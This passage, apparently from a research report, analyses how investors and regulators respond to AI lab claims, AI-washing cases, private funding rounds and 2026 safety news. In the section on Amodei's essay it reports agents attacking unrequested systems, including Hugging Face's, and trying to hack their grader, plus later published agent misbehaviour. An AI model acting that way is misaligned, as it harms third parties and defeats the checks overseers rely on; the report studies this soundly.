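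Minturn's undergraduate thesis, *Abnormal Returns Associated with AI Disclosures in Earnings Reports* (2026), found a larger effect in 4,898 quarterly reports from S&P 500 companies. Reports that mentioned AI had abnormal returns 0.76 percentage points higher than those that didn't. After Minturn controlled for whether the report came before or after the release of ChatGPT, the difference fell to 0.49 points and was no longer statistically significant, so part of the original gap probably came from comparing different periods.

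There was a larger difference among companies that mentioned AI, with technology companies returning about 3.3 points more than the rest. Technology companies are more likely to have AI products to sell, so investors may have been responding to the products. None of these studies separated true statements from false ones, but based on their results, non-technology companies have little reason to think that a vague mention of AI will lift their shares.

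### The cases over AI washing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of falsely claiming to use AI. Delphia had said its AI could predict which companies were "about to make it big" (Fortune, 2024). US authorities have since pursued several start-ups and one small listed company.

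| Company | Main allegation | Money raised | Action and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Did not use AI as it claimed to choose investments | – | Settled March 2024, $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | Falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | – | Settled March 2024, $175,000 |
| Joonko | Lied about customers and revenue of its AI recruiting service | At least $21 million | SEC and criminal charges, June 2024 |
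| AllHere | Lied about revenue and customers of its education chatbot | Nearly $10 million | Criminal charges, November 2024 |
| Presto Automation | Hid how often people had to help its AI take drive-through orders | Publicly traded | Settled January 2025, no fine |
| Nate | Said that AI completed purchases when workers did it by hand | More than $42 million | SEC and criminal charges, April 2025 |
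| GenesisAI | Misstated expected revenue, valuation and demand | More than $5.3 million | Settled August 2026 |

In several of these cases, the alleged lies were about ordinary business facts. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), its complaint concerns revenue forecasts, the company's valuation and customer demand, not what the company's software could do. GenesisAI raised its money through crowdfunding between December 2019 and 2024, according to Investment Executive's *AI startup misled investors*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere. Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, in *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*,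 saw the Joonko case as an extension of the SEC's campaign to private companies.

The Nate and Presto cases relate more directly to exaggerated capability. Customers of Nate's shopping app could see that their orders went through, but they couldn't see that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were filling in the forms, and investors couldn't easily see this either.

Some recent fraud cases have almost nothing to do with AI itself, and the fraudsters could have used any fashionable technology as bait. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC lawsuit over a fake trading platform that took $12.5 million from more than 300 people with invented AI trading signals. Including related schemes, the losses passed $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

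The fines are small, partly because the companies often have no money left. Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission, won an $18 million judgment against Air AI for misleading small businesses about what they would earn, but the operators will pay only $50,000, according to CFO Dive. The threat of prison probably deters founders more, but prosecutors have used it in cases of outright fabrication, not over flattering test results.

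### Why a flattering benchmark score is hard to punish

Shareholders can also sue. Johannesson and colleagues report that AI cases made up more than 40% of the 2025 class actions listed under "Current Trend", a category for fashionable subjects in Stanford's database of securities lawsuits. In June 2025, for example, Apple's shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had promoted new AI features for its Siri assistant a year earlier without a working prototype. Apple had since postponed the features.

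To win a typical fraud case over shares bought on the stock market, US investors must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important
- it meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth
- they relied on the statement when they traded
- the truth, when it came out, caused their loss

Courts usually presume that investors relied on a company's statement if its shares trade in an efficient market, because the price should reflect public information. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, and both sides use event studies to argue whether it did. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss, and for some charges it only has to prove carelessness. Prosecutors must prove willful wrongdoing beyond a reasonable doubt.

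A lawsuit over Maverick's leaderboard score would have struggled with nearly all of these requirements. The score was real, and the footnote disclosed that Meta had tuned the model. Shareholders could have argued that the chart was still misleading, since most readers would assume it described the model they could download. But they would also have had to show that one leaderboard mattered to the value of a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising. To show a loss, they would have needed a fall in the share price when the truth came out, but Meta's shares did slightly better than the market on the day of LMArena's statement.

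Investors would find it even harder to sue over the 26 unpublished variants. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a company's silence unless it made a statement misleading. A lab that publishes a true score without mentioning its other attempts therefore has a good defense, unless it also claims that the score is typical.

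Investors have an even harder time suing private labs, because without a market price each investor must usually prove that they personally relied on the claim. The law is stricter about statements in a listing document, which now matters for Anthropic. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That search could catch another case like Presto's, but probably not another leaderboard score like Llama 4 Maverick's.

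### Who believes the claims

Stein's prediction fits the frontier labs better than the start-ups. Software developers tried Maverick over its first weekend, noticed that it was worse than its rank suggested, and found the footnote. LMArena published its evidence within three days, so any investors who believed the score at first had little time to trade on it.

By contrast, investors in the start-ups were fooled, if the allegations are true. GenesisAI raised money for more than four years, often from people who could not inspect its accounts. Professional investors in Nate had better access and still missed the manual work. The cases differ because anyone can test a released model, but only the company can show how many of its orders a computer handled.

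Frontier labs therefore also have more room to exaggerate about models they have not released. Meta's claims for Behemoth stood for about six weeks before the report of a delay cast doubt on them, while Maverick's score came into doubt within a few days. If a lab describes a model that only its staff or chosen partners can use, the public may not be able to test it for months.

Exaggerated claims could also make rivals hurry, even if no investor believes them. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 when all capabilities are public. If the runner-up exaggerates its capability by 0.1 and the leader believes it, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4. The leader could correct this mistake by testing the rival's model, as developers did with Maverick, but only after its release.

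## Private funding rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and labs without products

For most of this period, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price that a flattering benchmark score could raise. They sold shares privately a few times a year, at prices negotiated with investors who could ask questions and inspect the accounts. The usual measure of that price is the post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by a funding round, including the new money.

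Event studies cannot measure how these investors reacted to a model release, because private labs have no daily share price. Researchers can still check whether the labs' valuations tracked revenue or releases more closely.

### Revenue and releases

The table shows the main rounds, in billions of dollars. Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic has no row for 2024 because Amazon provided most of the company's funding that year, through notes convertible into shares.

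| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 6.6 | 157 | about 4 | 39 | o1-preview, September |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | 40 | 300 | over 4 | under 75 | GPT-4.5, February |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 24 | 36 | GPT-5.4, shortly before |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 15 by 12 November | about 1,265 | 50 | 25 | GPT-6 Cyber, November |
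| Anthropic, March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | about 1 | 62 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 5 | 37 | Claude Opus 4.1, August |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 14 | 27 | Claude Opus 4.6, February |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 47 | 21 | Claude Opus 4.8, same day |
| xAI, May 2024 | 6 | 24 | – | – | Grok-1.5, spring |
| xAI, July 2025 | 10, half of it debt | 80 (reported) | – | – | Grok 4, July |
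| xAI, January 2026 | 20 | 230 (reported) | – | – | Grok 4.1, November 2025 |

When OpenAI closed its March round, it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, up from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Constellation Research's *Anthropic nears $1T valuation, releases Opus 4.8* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for February, and Anthropic itself reported its revenue for May.

Reports of OpenAI's latest revenue differ. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put it near $70 billion on 1 October, while *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives $50 billion "net". The difference may be money that OpenAI passes on to partners. Deutscher also describes the $50 billion as a 77% rise in a year, which would mean $28 billion in autumn 2025. That is more than OpenAI reported the following March, so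 at least one of these figures must use a different definition.

xAI's valuations are the least reliable. The $80 billion that Fortune (2025) reported matches the value Elon Musk chose in March 2025 when he merged xAI with his social network X. He controlled both companies, so no outside investor had bargained over that price.

Existing shareholders' gain between two funding rounds is the rise from the valuation after the first round's investment to the valuation before the second's. For Anthropic's round of May 2026, that was a rise from $380 billion to $900 billion.

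| Period | Gain for existing shares | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March to September 2025 | 176% | about 400% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 to March 2026 | 143% | up to 500% |
| Anthropic, February to May 2026 | 137% | 236% |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to February 2026 | 91% | 180% |
| OpenAI, March to November 2026 | 47% | 108% |

Revenue grew faster than value in all five periods, and shareholders mostly gained more when revenue grew more. There is no sign that investors paid extra for releases, though five periods of different lengths are a tiny sample.

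Release dates alone cannot establish whether a model release affected the price of a funding round. Andrews and Farboodi counted sixteen major release dates at four labs in 2025, or about four each. A lab that releases a model every three months is never more than about six weeks from a release, so almost any funding round will have one nearby. Sometimes the nearest release came too late to influence the price. Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 on the day it announced its May round, after investors had agreed to the terms. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, a day before the first $11 billion reportedly arrived and two weeks after it had settled on a valuation. Investors may have tried these models before release, but this cannot be determined from the public dates.

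Revenue also depends on model releases. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and sped up after GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, helped by new office and coding products. A release can therefore raise a lab's valuation months later by attracting paying customers. In that case, an impressive announcement does little for the valuation until customers follow.

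Anthropic's May round fits this explanation. The company was still withholding Mythos, its strongest model, from the public when it raised $65 billion, its largest round at that point, at more than twice February's valuation. Investors may have expected a public version soon, and they might have paid even more if Mythos had been on sale.

Prices can also be months out of date. In April 2026 Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, according to *Anthropic's valuation*, an unofficial page that tracks the company's funding. That was Anthropic's valuation in February's round before the new money was added, although its announcements had since shaken software and security stocks. Disagreement among investors can also be large enough to hide the effect of almost any single model. Deutscher reports that one Anthropic shareholder suggested listing at closer to $1 trillion,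 less than two weeks before the company went public at $1.5 trillion.

### What a lower valuation costs

If a lab raises $20 billion from investors who value it at $300 billion before the new money, they get 20/320 of the company, or 6.25%. If a disappointing model lowers that value by 10%, to $270 billion, they get 20/290, or 6.90%. The existing owners give up an extra 0.65% of the company, worth about $1.9 billion at its $290 billion value after the investment.

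The general formula is:

cost = money raised × fall in valuation × share the owners would have kept

In this example, the loss is $20 billion × 10% × 93.75%, or $1.875 billion. The loss grows with the amount a lab raises, from zero if it raises nothing. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If that valuation had been 10% lower, raising the same amount would have cost its existing owners an extra $10.5 billion, or more than five months of OpenAI's revenue.

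Suppose the lab in the example could avoid the 10% fall in its valuation by skipping a month of safety tests. Even entirely selfish owners would be better off running the tests if doing so cut the chance of a company-destroying accident by more than 0.65 percentage points. For OpenAI in March, the threshold would have been about 1.3 points. By this measure, a 10% lower valuation should put only modest pressure on a lab to hurry, and the pressure should be strongest just before a very large round.

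In September 2026 OpenAI was in early talks for its latest round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. By 1 October it was asking for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported that some investors had objected and that the company had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion before new money. This $150 billion cut in valuation would have cost OpenAI's owners about $3.1 billion if the company had raised the full $30 billion it was seeking. On the $15 billion that 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported by 12 November, the cost was about $1.6 billion.

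The $50 billion revenue figure became public on 8 October, after the first target and before the second, so disappointing revenue could explain the change. But the investors negotiating with OpenAI had probably seen its accounts before then. Google also released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, which may have made OpenAI look less dominant. And $1.4 trillion was only an asking price, while the final figure was slightly above the one in the September talks.

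The pressure on a lab is greater than dilution alone suggests. Employees who are about to sell shares lose the full 10%, about fifteen times what dilution costs them on each share they keep. A funding round can also bring more than money. Dina reported that while OpenAI was negotiating with investors from the United Arab Emirates, it was also seeking more computing capacity there. A lab that lost such a deal might have trouble replacing it at any price.

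The largest omission is the risk that the lab fails to raise any money. If that would halve the value of a $300 billion lab, each extra percentage point of risk costs its owners $1.5 billion on average. A delay that made failure 1.25 points more likely would cost them as much as the 10% discount. The risk is serious for OpenAI because it had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments in July, according to Deutscher, which is over thirteen times its annualized net revenue.

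Competition for money can also affect a lab's schedule. *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) describes a Reuters report that OpenAI wanted to secure its investors before Anthropic's listing in mid-November. On 22 October, OpenAI asked them to sign by the end of the following week. Anthropic's plans hurried OpenAI's fundraising, but there is no evidence that they hurried a model.

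### Labs with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence as its only product. Three months later it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By February 2025 it was seeking more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*), and it later raised $2 billion at $32 billion. It had published no research and had no revenue.

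The high valuation need not mean that investors expected SSI to succeed. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public. An investor who buys into SSI at $32 billion breaks even on average if SSI has about a 2% chance of reaching that value. Later dilution and the years of waiting raise this threshold, but an investor who is nearly certain that SSI will fail could still reasonably buy.

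Investors might have been paying for secrecy, for Sutskever's reputation or for the chance to do research without rushing out products. His reputation best explains the first rounds, since a three-month-old company had few results to keep secret. In 2025, investors also put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. It released its first model in July 2026. The two labs differed in how much they released, but both had famous founders from OpenAI, which supports the reputation explanation. Two successful fundraisers are weak evidence, however, because other well-known researchers may have tried to raise money and failed.

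A lab can keep its research secret from the public and still show it to investors. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it was investing in SSI after "obtaining rare access" to the company's closely guarded research. This fits the disclosure models, in which a lab keeps quiet because competitors would learn from what it says. By showing its work to one investor in private, a lab can prove what it has without helping most competitors. Nvidia's decision is therefore some evidence that SSI had promising results, though the evidence is weaker because Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI needed.

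The freedom from release pressure has limits. In late 2025 SSI planned to do research without commercial releases, and Sutskever would not discuss his technical ideas, according to The Decoder (2025). In July 2026 SSI declared its research "worth scaling" and said that Nvidia's money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. If so, SSI had about two years before investors began to press for one. However, the report does not identify these investors, and SSI may have wanted to release a model anyway.

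Investors also promoted a model that the public could not test. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August 2026. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, then wrote that he had tried a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, described clues that pointed to SSI. Such praise is easy for an investor to give and could raise the value of his stake, while the lab can avoid making any claim itself.

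Labs without products also get much less money. Globes reported that SSI had raised about $7 billion by August 2026. That is less than 6% of what OpenAI raised in its March round alone. A lab that wants to compete in training the largest models still needs revenue from customers, or an investor willing to provide that money instead.

### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Globes put Nvidia's investment in SSI at about $5 billion and expected SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited Bloomberg's vaguer figure of several billion dollars. If SSI spends all $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, Nvidia gets its cash back, records $5 billion of sales and keeps its shares in SSI. At a valuation of $32 billion before the investment, those shares would be 13.5% of the company. Nvidia's costs are roughly a quarter of its sales, so the stake would effectively cost it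 about $1.25 billion, the cost of producing the systems. If chips are scarce, Nvidia also gives up what another customer would have paid for them.

A supplier can therefore afford to pay more for shares than an ordinary investor, and may have other reasons to buy. 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and describes the deal as part of Nvidia's effort to secure prominent AI labs as customers. In March 2026 Nvidia also invested in Thinking Machines Lab, which agreed to install enough Nvidia systems to use at least one gigawatt of electric power. When a supplier helps set a lab's valuation, that valuation is a less reliable sign of what investors think of the lab's models.

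Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank were the main investors in OpenAI's March round. Anthropic's investors include suppliers too. Its May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. When it announced the round, Anthropic also listed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom.

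These investors profit when labs use more computing power, whether or not a model comes out this month, so they have less reason than other shareholders to object to a delay for testing, provided the lab keeps training models and buying chips. But their money could still speed up the race, since SSI would have waited much longer for ten times the computing power if it had needed to find customers first.

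### Stakes in labs and the profits of listed companies

A funding round at a private lab can change the reported profits of a listed company. Under US accounting rules, a company that owns a small stake in a private business usually updates the stake's value when someone buys similar shares at a new price. Any gain counts as profit even if the company hasn't sold any of the stake. Amazon reported $9.5 billion of pretax gains on Anthropic for the quarter to September 2025, when Anthropic's valuation reached $183 billion. Amazon's total after-tax profit for that quarter was $21.2 billion. If Google bought Anthropic shares for $10 billion in April 2026 at February's price, they were worth roughly $25 billion by the end of May.

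Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger, so it has instead deducted its share of OpenAI's losses from its own profit. This reduced its profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. In the next quarter, OpenAI's restructuring gave Microsoft a net accounting gain of $7.6 billion. Under these two methods, Amazon's and Alphabet's reported profits rise when investors value Anthropic more highly, while Microsoft's profit is reduced when OpenAI spends more on the race than it earns.

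These rules could encourage cloud companies to accept high prices in funding rounds. A company with a $50 billion stake could invest $5 billion in a round that values the lab 10% higher, then report a $5 billion paper gain on its existing stake. This incentive is unlikely to explain Anthropic's May valuation, because most of the $65 billion came from other investors, who would lose money by overpaying. The cloud companies' shareholders can also see these gains in the accounts and ignore them when they judge the business.

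### Conditions on the money

The best-known conditions set by investors concern OpenAI's legal structure. Investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. The March 2025 round could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. In August 2025 the company still needed Microsoft's approval, according to Fortune, but it completed the restructuring in October.

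The condition that investors attached to OpenAI's funding is stronger evidence that investors influenced a lab than any share price movement after a model release. They made $20 billion depend on OpenAI changing its structure by a set date, and they got what they asked for. OpenAI's management also wanted the change, because the old structure made it hard to raise money, so the condition may have had more effect on when OpenAI restructured than on whether it did.

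Other conditions concern computing power. In a letter of intent, NVIDIA (2025) planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of NVIDIA's systems. Such terms reward a lab for building data centers quickly but don't set a deadline for releasing a model. In the March 2026 round, Amazon reportedly made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment depend on conditions such as a stock market listing or the development of AGI. If that is accurate, the AGI condition would reward capability directly, but AGI is so hard to define that few companies could plan their releases around it.

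Conditions like these also mean that a lab can receive less cash than the announced amount. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital". Verdict reported that OpenAI had set out in February to raise $110 billion, so investors promised more than it first sought, but some of the money could arrive late or never.

### Whether investors asked about safety

There is little public evidence that investors in these rounds asked about safety. In its May announcement, Anthropic named safety and interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, as the first use of the new money. The announcement also quoted four investors, who praised Claude's adoption, the speed of technical progress, the company's culture and mission, and its place in large businesses. None of them mentioned safety. OpenAI's March announcement discussed computing power, products and revenue at length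 but did not mention safety.

Press releases are advertisements, so they reveal little about what investors asked in private. Investors may have studied Anthropic's safety rules closely and seen no reason to discuss them in public. The known funding conditions are more informative because investors cared about them enough to put them in a contract. These conditions concern restructuring, data centers, a stock market listing and possibly AGI. A safety condition could work the same way, with part of the money depending on an outside audit or on finishing certain tests before a release.

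A government shareholder might have more reason to ask for one, since it would bear some of the cost of a disaster. According to Sacra, OpenAI was in preliminary talks in July 2026 about giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at March's valuation. The parties had not disclosed whether the government would get voting rights.

SSI's investors chose a company with safety in its name, and Nvidia's announcement described SSI's goal as a "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. In the announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he hoped SSI would make breakthroughs on Nvidia's systems. Globes described pressure on SSI for a product. It also reported that outside experts, guessing from rumors, thought SSI had found a way for models to keep learning after training but were not at all sure that it had made them safer.

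## How markets took the calls for a slowdown and other safety news of 2026

Announcements of private funding rounds seldom mention safety, so they show little about how investors would react if a lab slowed down. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly agreed that AI development should slow down, and technology shares fell on the next trading day. In November, Anthropic, by then a listed company, postponed training its next model, and its shares rose.

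### What the labs asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. A day later, there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI builds AI. Notebookcheck explained that they wanted a slowdown to be possible if it became necessary, and verifiable by outsiders, but were not asking anyone to stop yet. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies.

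Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

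His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. A lab can give evaluators access without delaying its releases, so this promise did little to slow the company. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

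*AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also agreed. President Trump did not agree, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Which shares fell

On Monday 14 September the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.6% and the S&P 500 fell 0.5%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. Chipmakers' shares fell much more. The table compares them with shares of companies that buy their chips or own part of an AI lab.

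| Company | Connection to the labs | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supplies chips, has invested in OpenAI | −3.4% |
| Micron | Supplies memory chips | −5.3% |
| SK Hynix | Supplies memory chips | down more than 6% |
| SoftBank | One of the largest investors in OpenAI | −10% |
| Amazon | Owns part of Anthropic, buys chips | −1.6% in the morning |
| Microsoft | Owns part of OpenAI, buys chips | +1.6% in the morning |
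| Alphabet | Owns part of Anthropic, builds its own models | almost +2% in the morning |
| Meta | Builds its own models | +1.4% in the morning |

Roytburg (2026) reports the morning figures in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Some chip stocks recovered part of their losses by the close. AMD had been down between 5% and 6% and ended the day down 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

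Nvidia's fall was unremarkable by itself. With the sensitivity of 2 and daily noise of 3% used for the DeepSeek selloff, its abnormal return was −2.4% and its t-value −0.8. The gap between chipmakers and chip buyers is more convincing. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Marvell were down an average of about 5% that morning, while the four large chip buyers were up an average of almost 1%. If this gap normally varies by about 2 percentage points a day, it was three times its usual size.

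Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. These worries could explain a fall in the whole market, but they don't easily explain why Alphabet and Microsoft rose, since higher interest rates should hurt them too. However, chip stocks usually swing more than others in either direction.

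### Less spending, or a penalty for caution

Investors may have sold chip stocks because they expected labs and cloud companies to buy fewer chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centers and rely on the ones they had. He said their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which caused its cash flow to surge.

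Alternatively, investors may have lowered their valuations of the labs that wanted to be careful. This is harder to test because Anthropic and OpenAI were still private. SpaceX was listed, but Musk had only endorsed someone else's proposal, and the company also earns money from rockets and satellites.

The share prices of the labs' part-owners offer only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. Alphabet and Amazon own similar stakes in Anthropic, but one company's shares rose and the other's fell. Shares of Microsoft and SoftBank, which both own part of OpenAI, also moved in opposite directions. The stakes held by Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are too small a part of each company's value for their share prices to reveal much.

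SoftBank is a better stand-in for OpenAI because its OpenAI stake makes up much more of its value. Its shares fell by as much as 13.2% during the day. But 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026) reported that Altman had also ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, partly because of his concerns about safety, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell OpenAI shares on a stock exchange. If that caused the fall, investors did react to a cautious decision, though one that delayed a share sale, not a model. SoftBank had also dropped 9% after Kimi K3 came out in July, so it tends to fall sharply on news that threatens OpenAI or the demand for computing power.

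The chip-spending explanation fits the evidence better. The same split appeared in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 made investors doubt that AI needed so many chips. Nvidia fell and Meta rose, without any call for caution to prompt the moves.

Even so, investors seem to have thought a real slowdown unlikely. If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, an abnormal fall of 2.4% implies that they thought it only 8 percentage points more likely than on Friday. They had known since July that many people at the labs wanted the option of slowing down, and the president had already played down the risks. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming because no lab had announced that it would stop training.

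Commentators disagreed about who would gain if the leading labs slowed down. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, wrote that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that China was not slowing down and that Zhipu had just raised another $5 billion. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when it asked everyone to slow down. If every lab slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead. Both could be right, because Ives was describing a slowdown by two labs, which would have different effects from a general one.

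Later deals suggest that the two private labs' caution did not lower their valuations much. OpenAI's autumn funding round and Anthropic's listing each valued the company more highly than its spring round had. But both labs' revenue had grown quickly, so the calls for a slowdown could have reduced these valuations somewhat without anyone noticing.

Nvidia, AMD and Micron suffered in September but kept funding Anthropic, and all three bought shares in the private sale alongside its listing. Chip suppliers could in principle press a lab to keep up its pace, since a slowdown would reduce their sales even if it did not hurt the lab. Their purchases suggest that they either did not expect a slowdown or thought Anthropic would do well anyway.

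### A forced withdrawal, incidents and resignations

Other safety news in 2026 was more concrete than a call to slow down, but its effect on prices is even harder to isolate. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came back on 1 July.

Investors may have bought Zhipu's shares on the Monday after the withdrawal because Anthropic's models were unavailable or because Zhipu had a new model, GLM-5.2. If the main reason was Anthropic's absence, Zhipu's appeal should have faded when Anthropic's models returned. But its shares rose again on 9 July, when it announced its share sale. This makes GLM-5.2 the more likely reason for the first jump, although the share sale itself could have pleased investors.

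The withdrawal was unlikely to move Amazon's or Alphabet's shares noticeably. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, or about $2.4 billion over the 19 days without the models. If the withdrawn models brought in a quarter of that, Anthropic lost about $600 million of sales, and Google's share of the loss was about $80 million. Fear of another such order could have cost more, but a 5% cut in Anthropic's valuation would have cost Google only about $6.5 billion, or 0.16% of Alphabet's value. Alphabet's shares ordinarily move 1.5% a day, so a flat price would be no evidence that investors were unconcerned about the order.

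Event studies of data breaches suggest how large a reaction to the OpenAI agents' attacks might have been. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days of announcing a breach. Companies that sold security products gained about 1.4%. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) also found an initial loss, but it soon stopped being statistically significant.

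Investors might have reacted more harshly than they do to a breached company, which is usually a victim, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attacks. But the attacks also showed that the agents were capable, which might have softened the reaction. A 2.1% fall in OpenAI's March valuation would have been $18 billion. If Microsoft is worth roughly $3 trillion and owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, that fall would have cut Microsoft's value by about 0.15%. An incident would have to cut OpenAI's value by about 40% before the loss in Microsoft's stock reached twice a normal day's noise.

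In the autumn, OpenAI published more cases of its agents misbehaving while it was negotiating its funding round. Investors had the chance to raise these cases with the company. They haggled over the price, but there is no evidence that the incidents were the reason.

Resignations are even harder to study because they came so close to other news. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned a few days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly. By the next Monday, any investor worried by his warning also had the essay to react to. Several other prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during the year, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them.

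The shares nevertheless closed 17% above the offer price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Public criticism from former staff did not keep buyers away, but it may have lowered the price they were willing to pay. New shares also often rise on their first day whatever the news.

### Slowing down alone or together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading AI developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be needed, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

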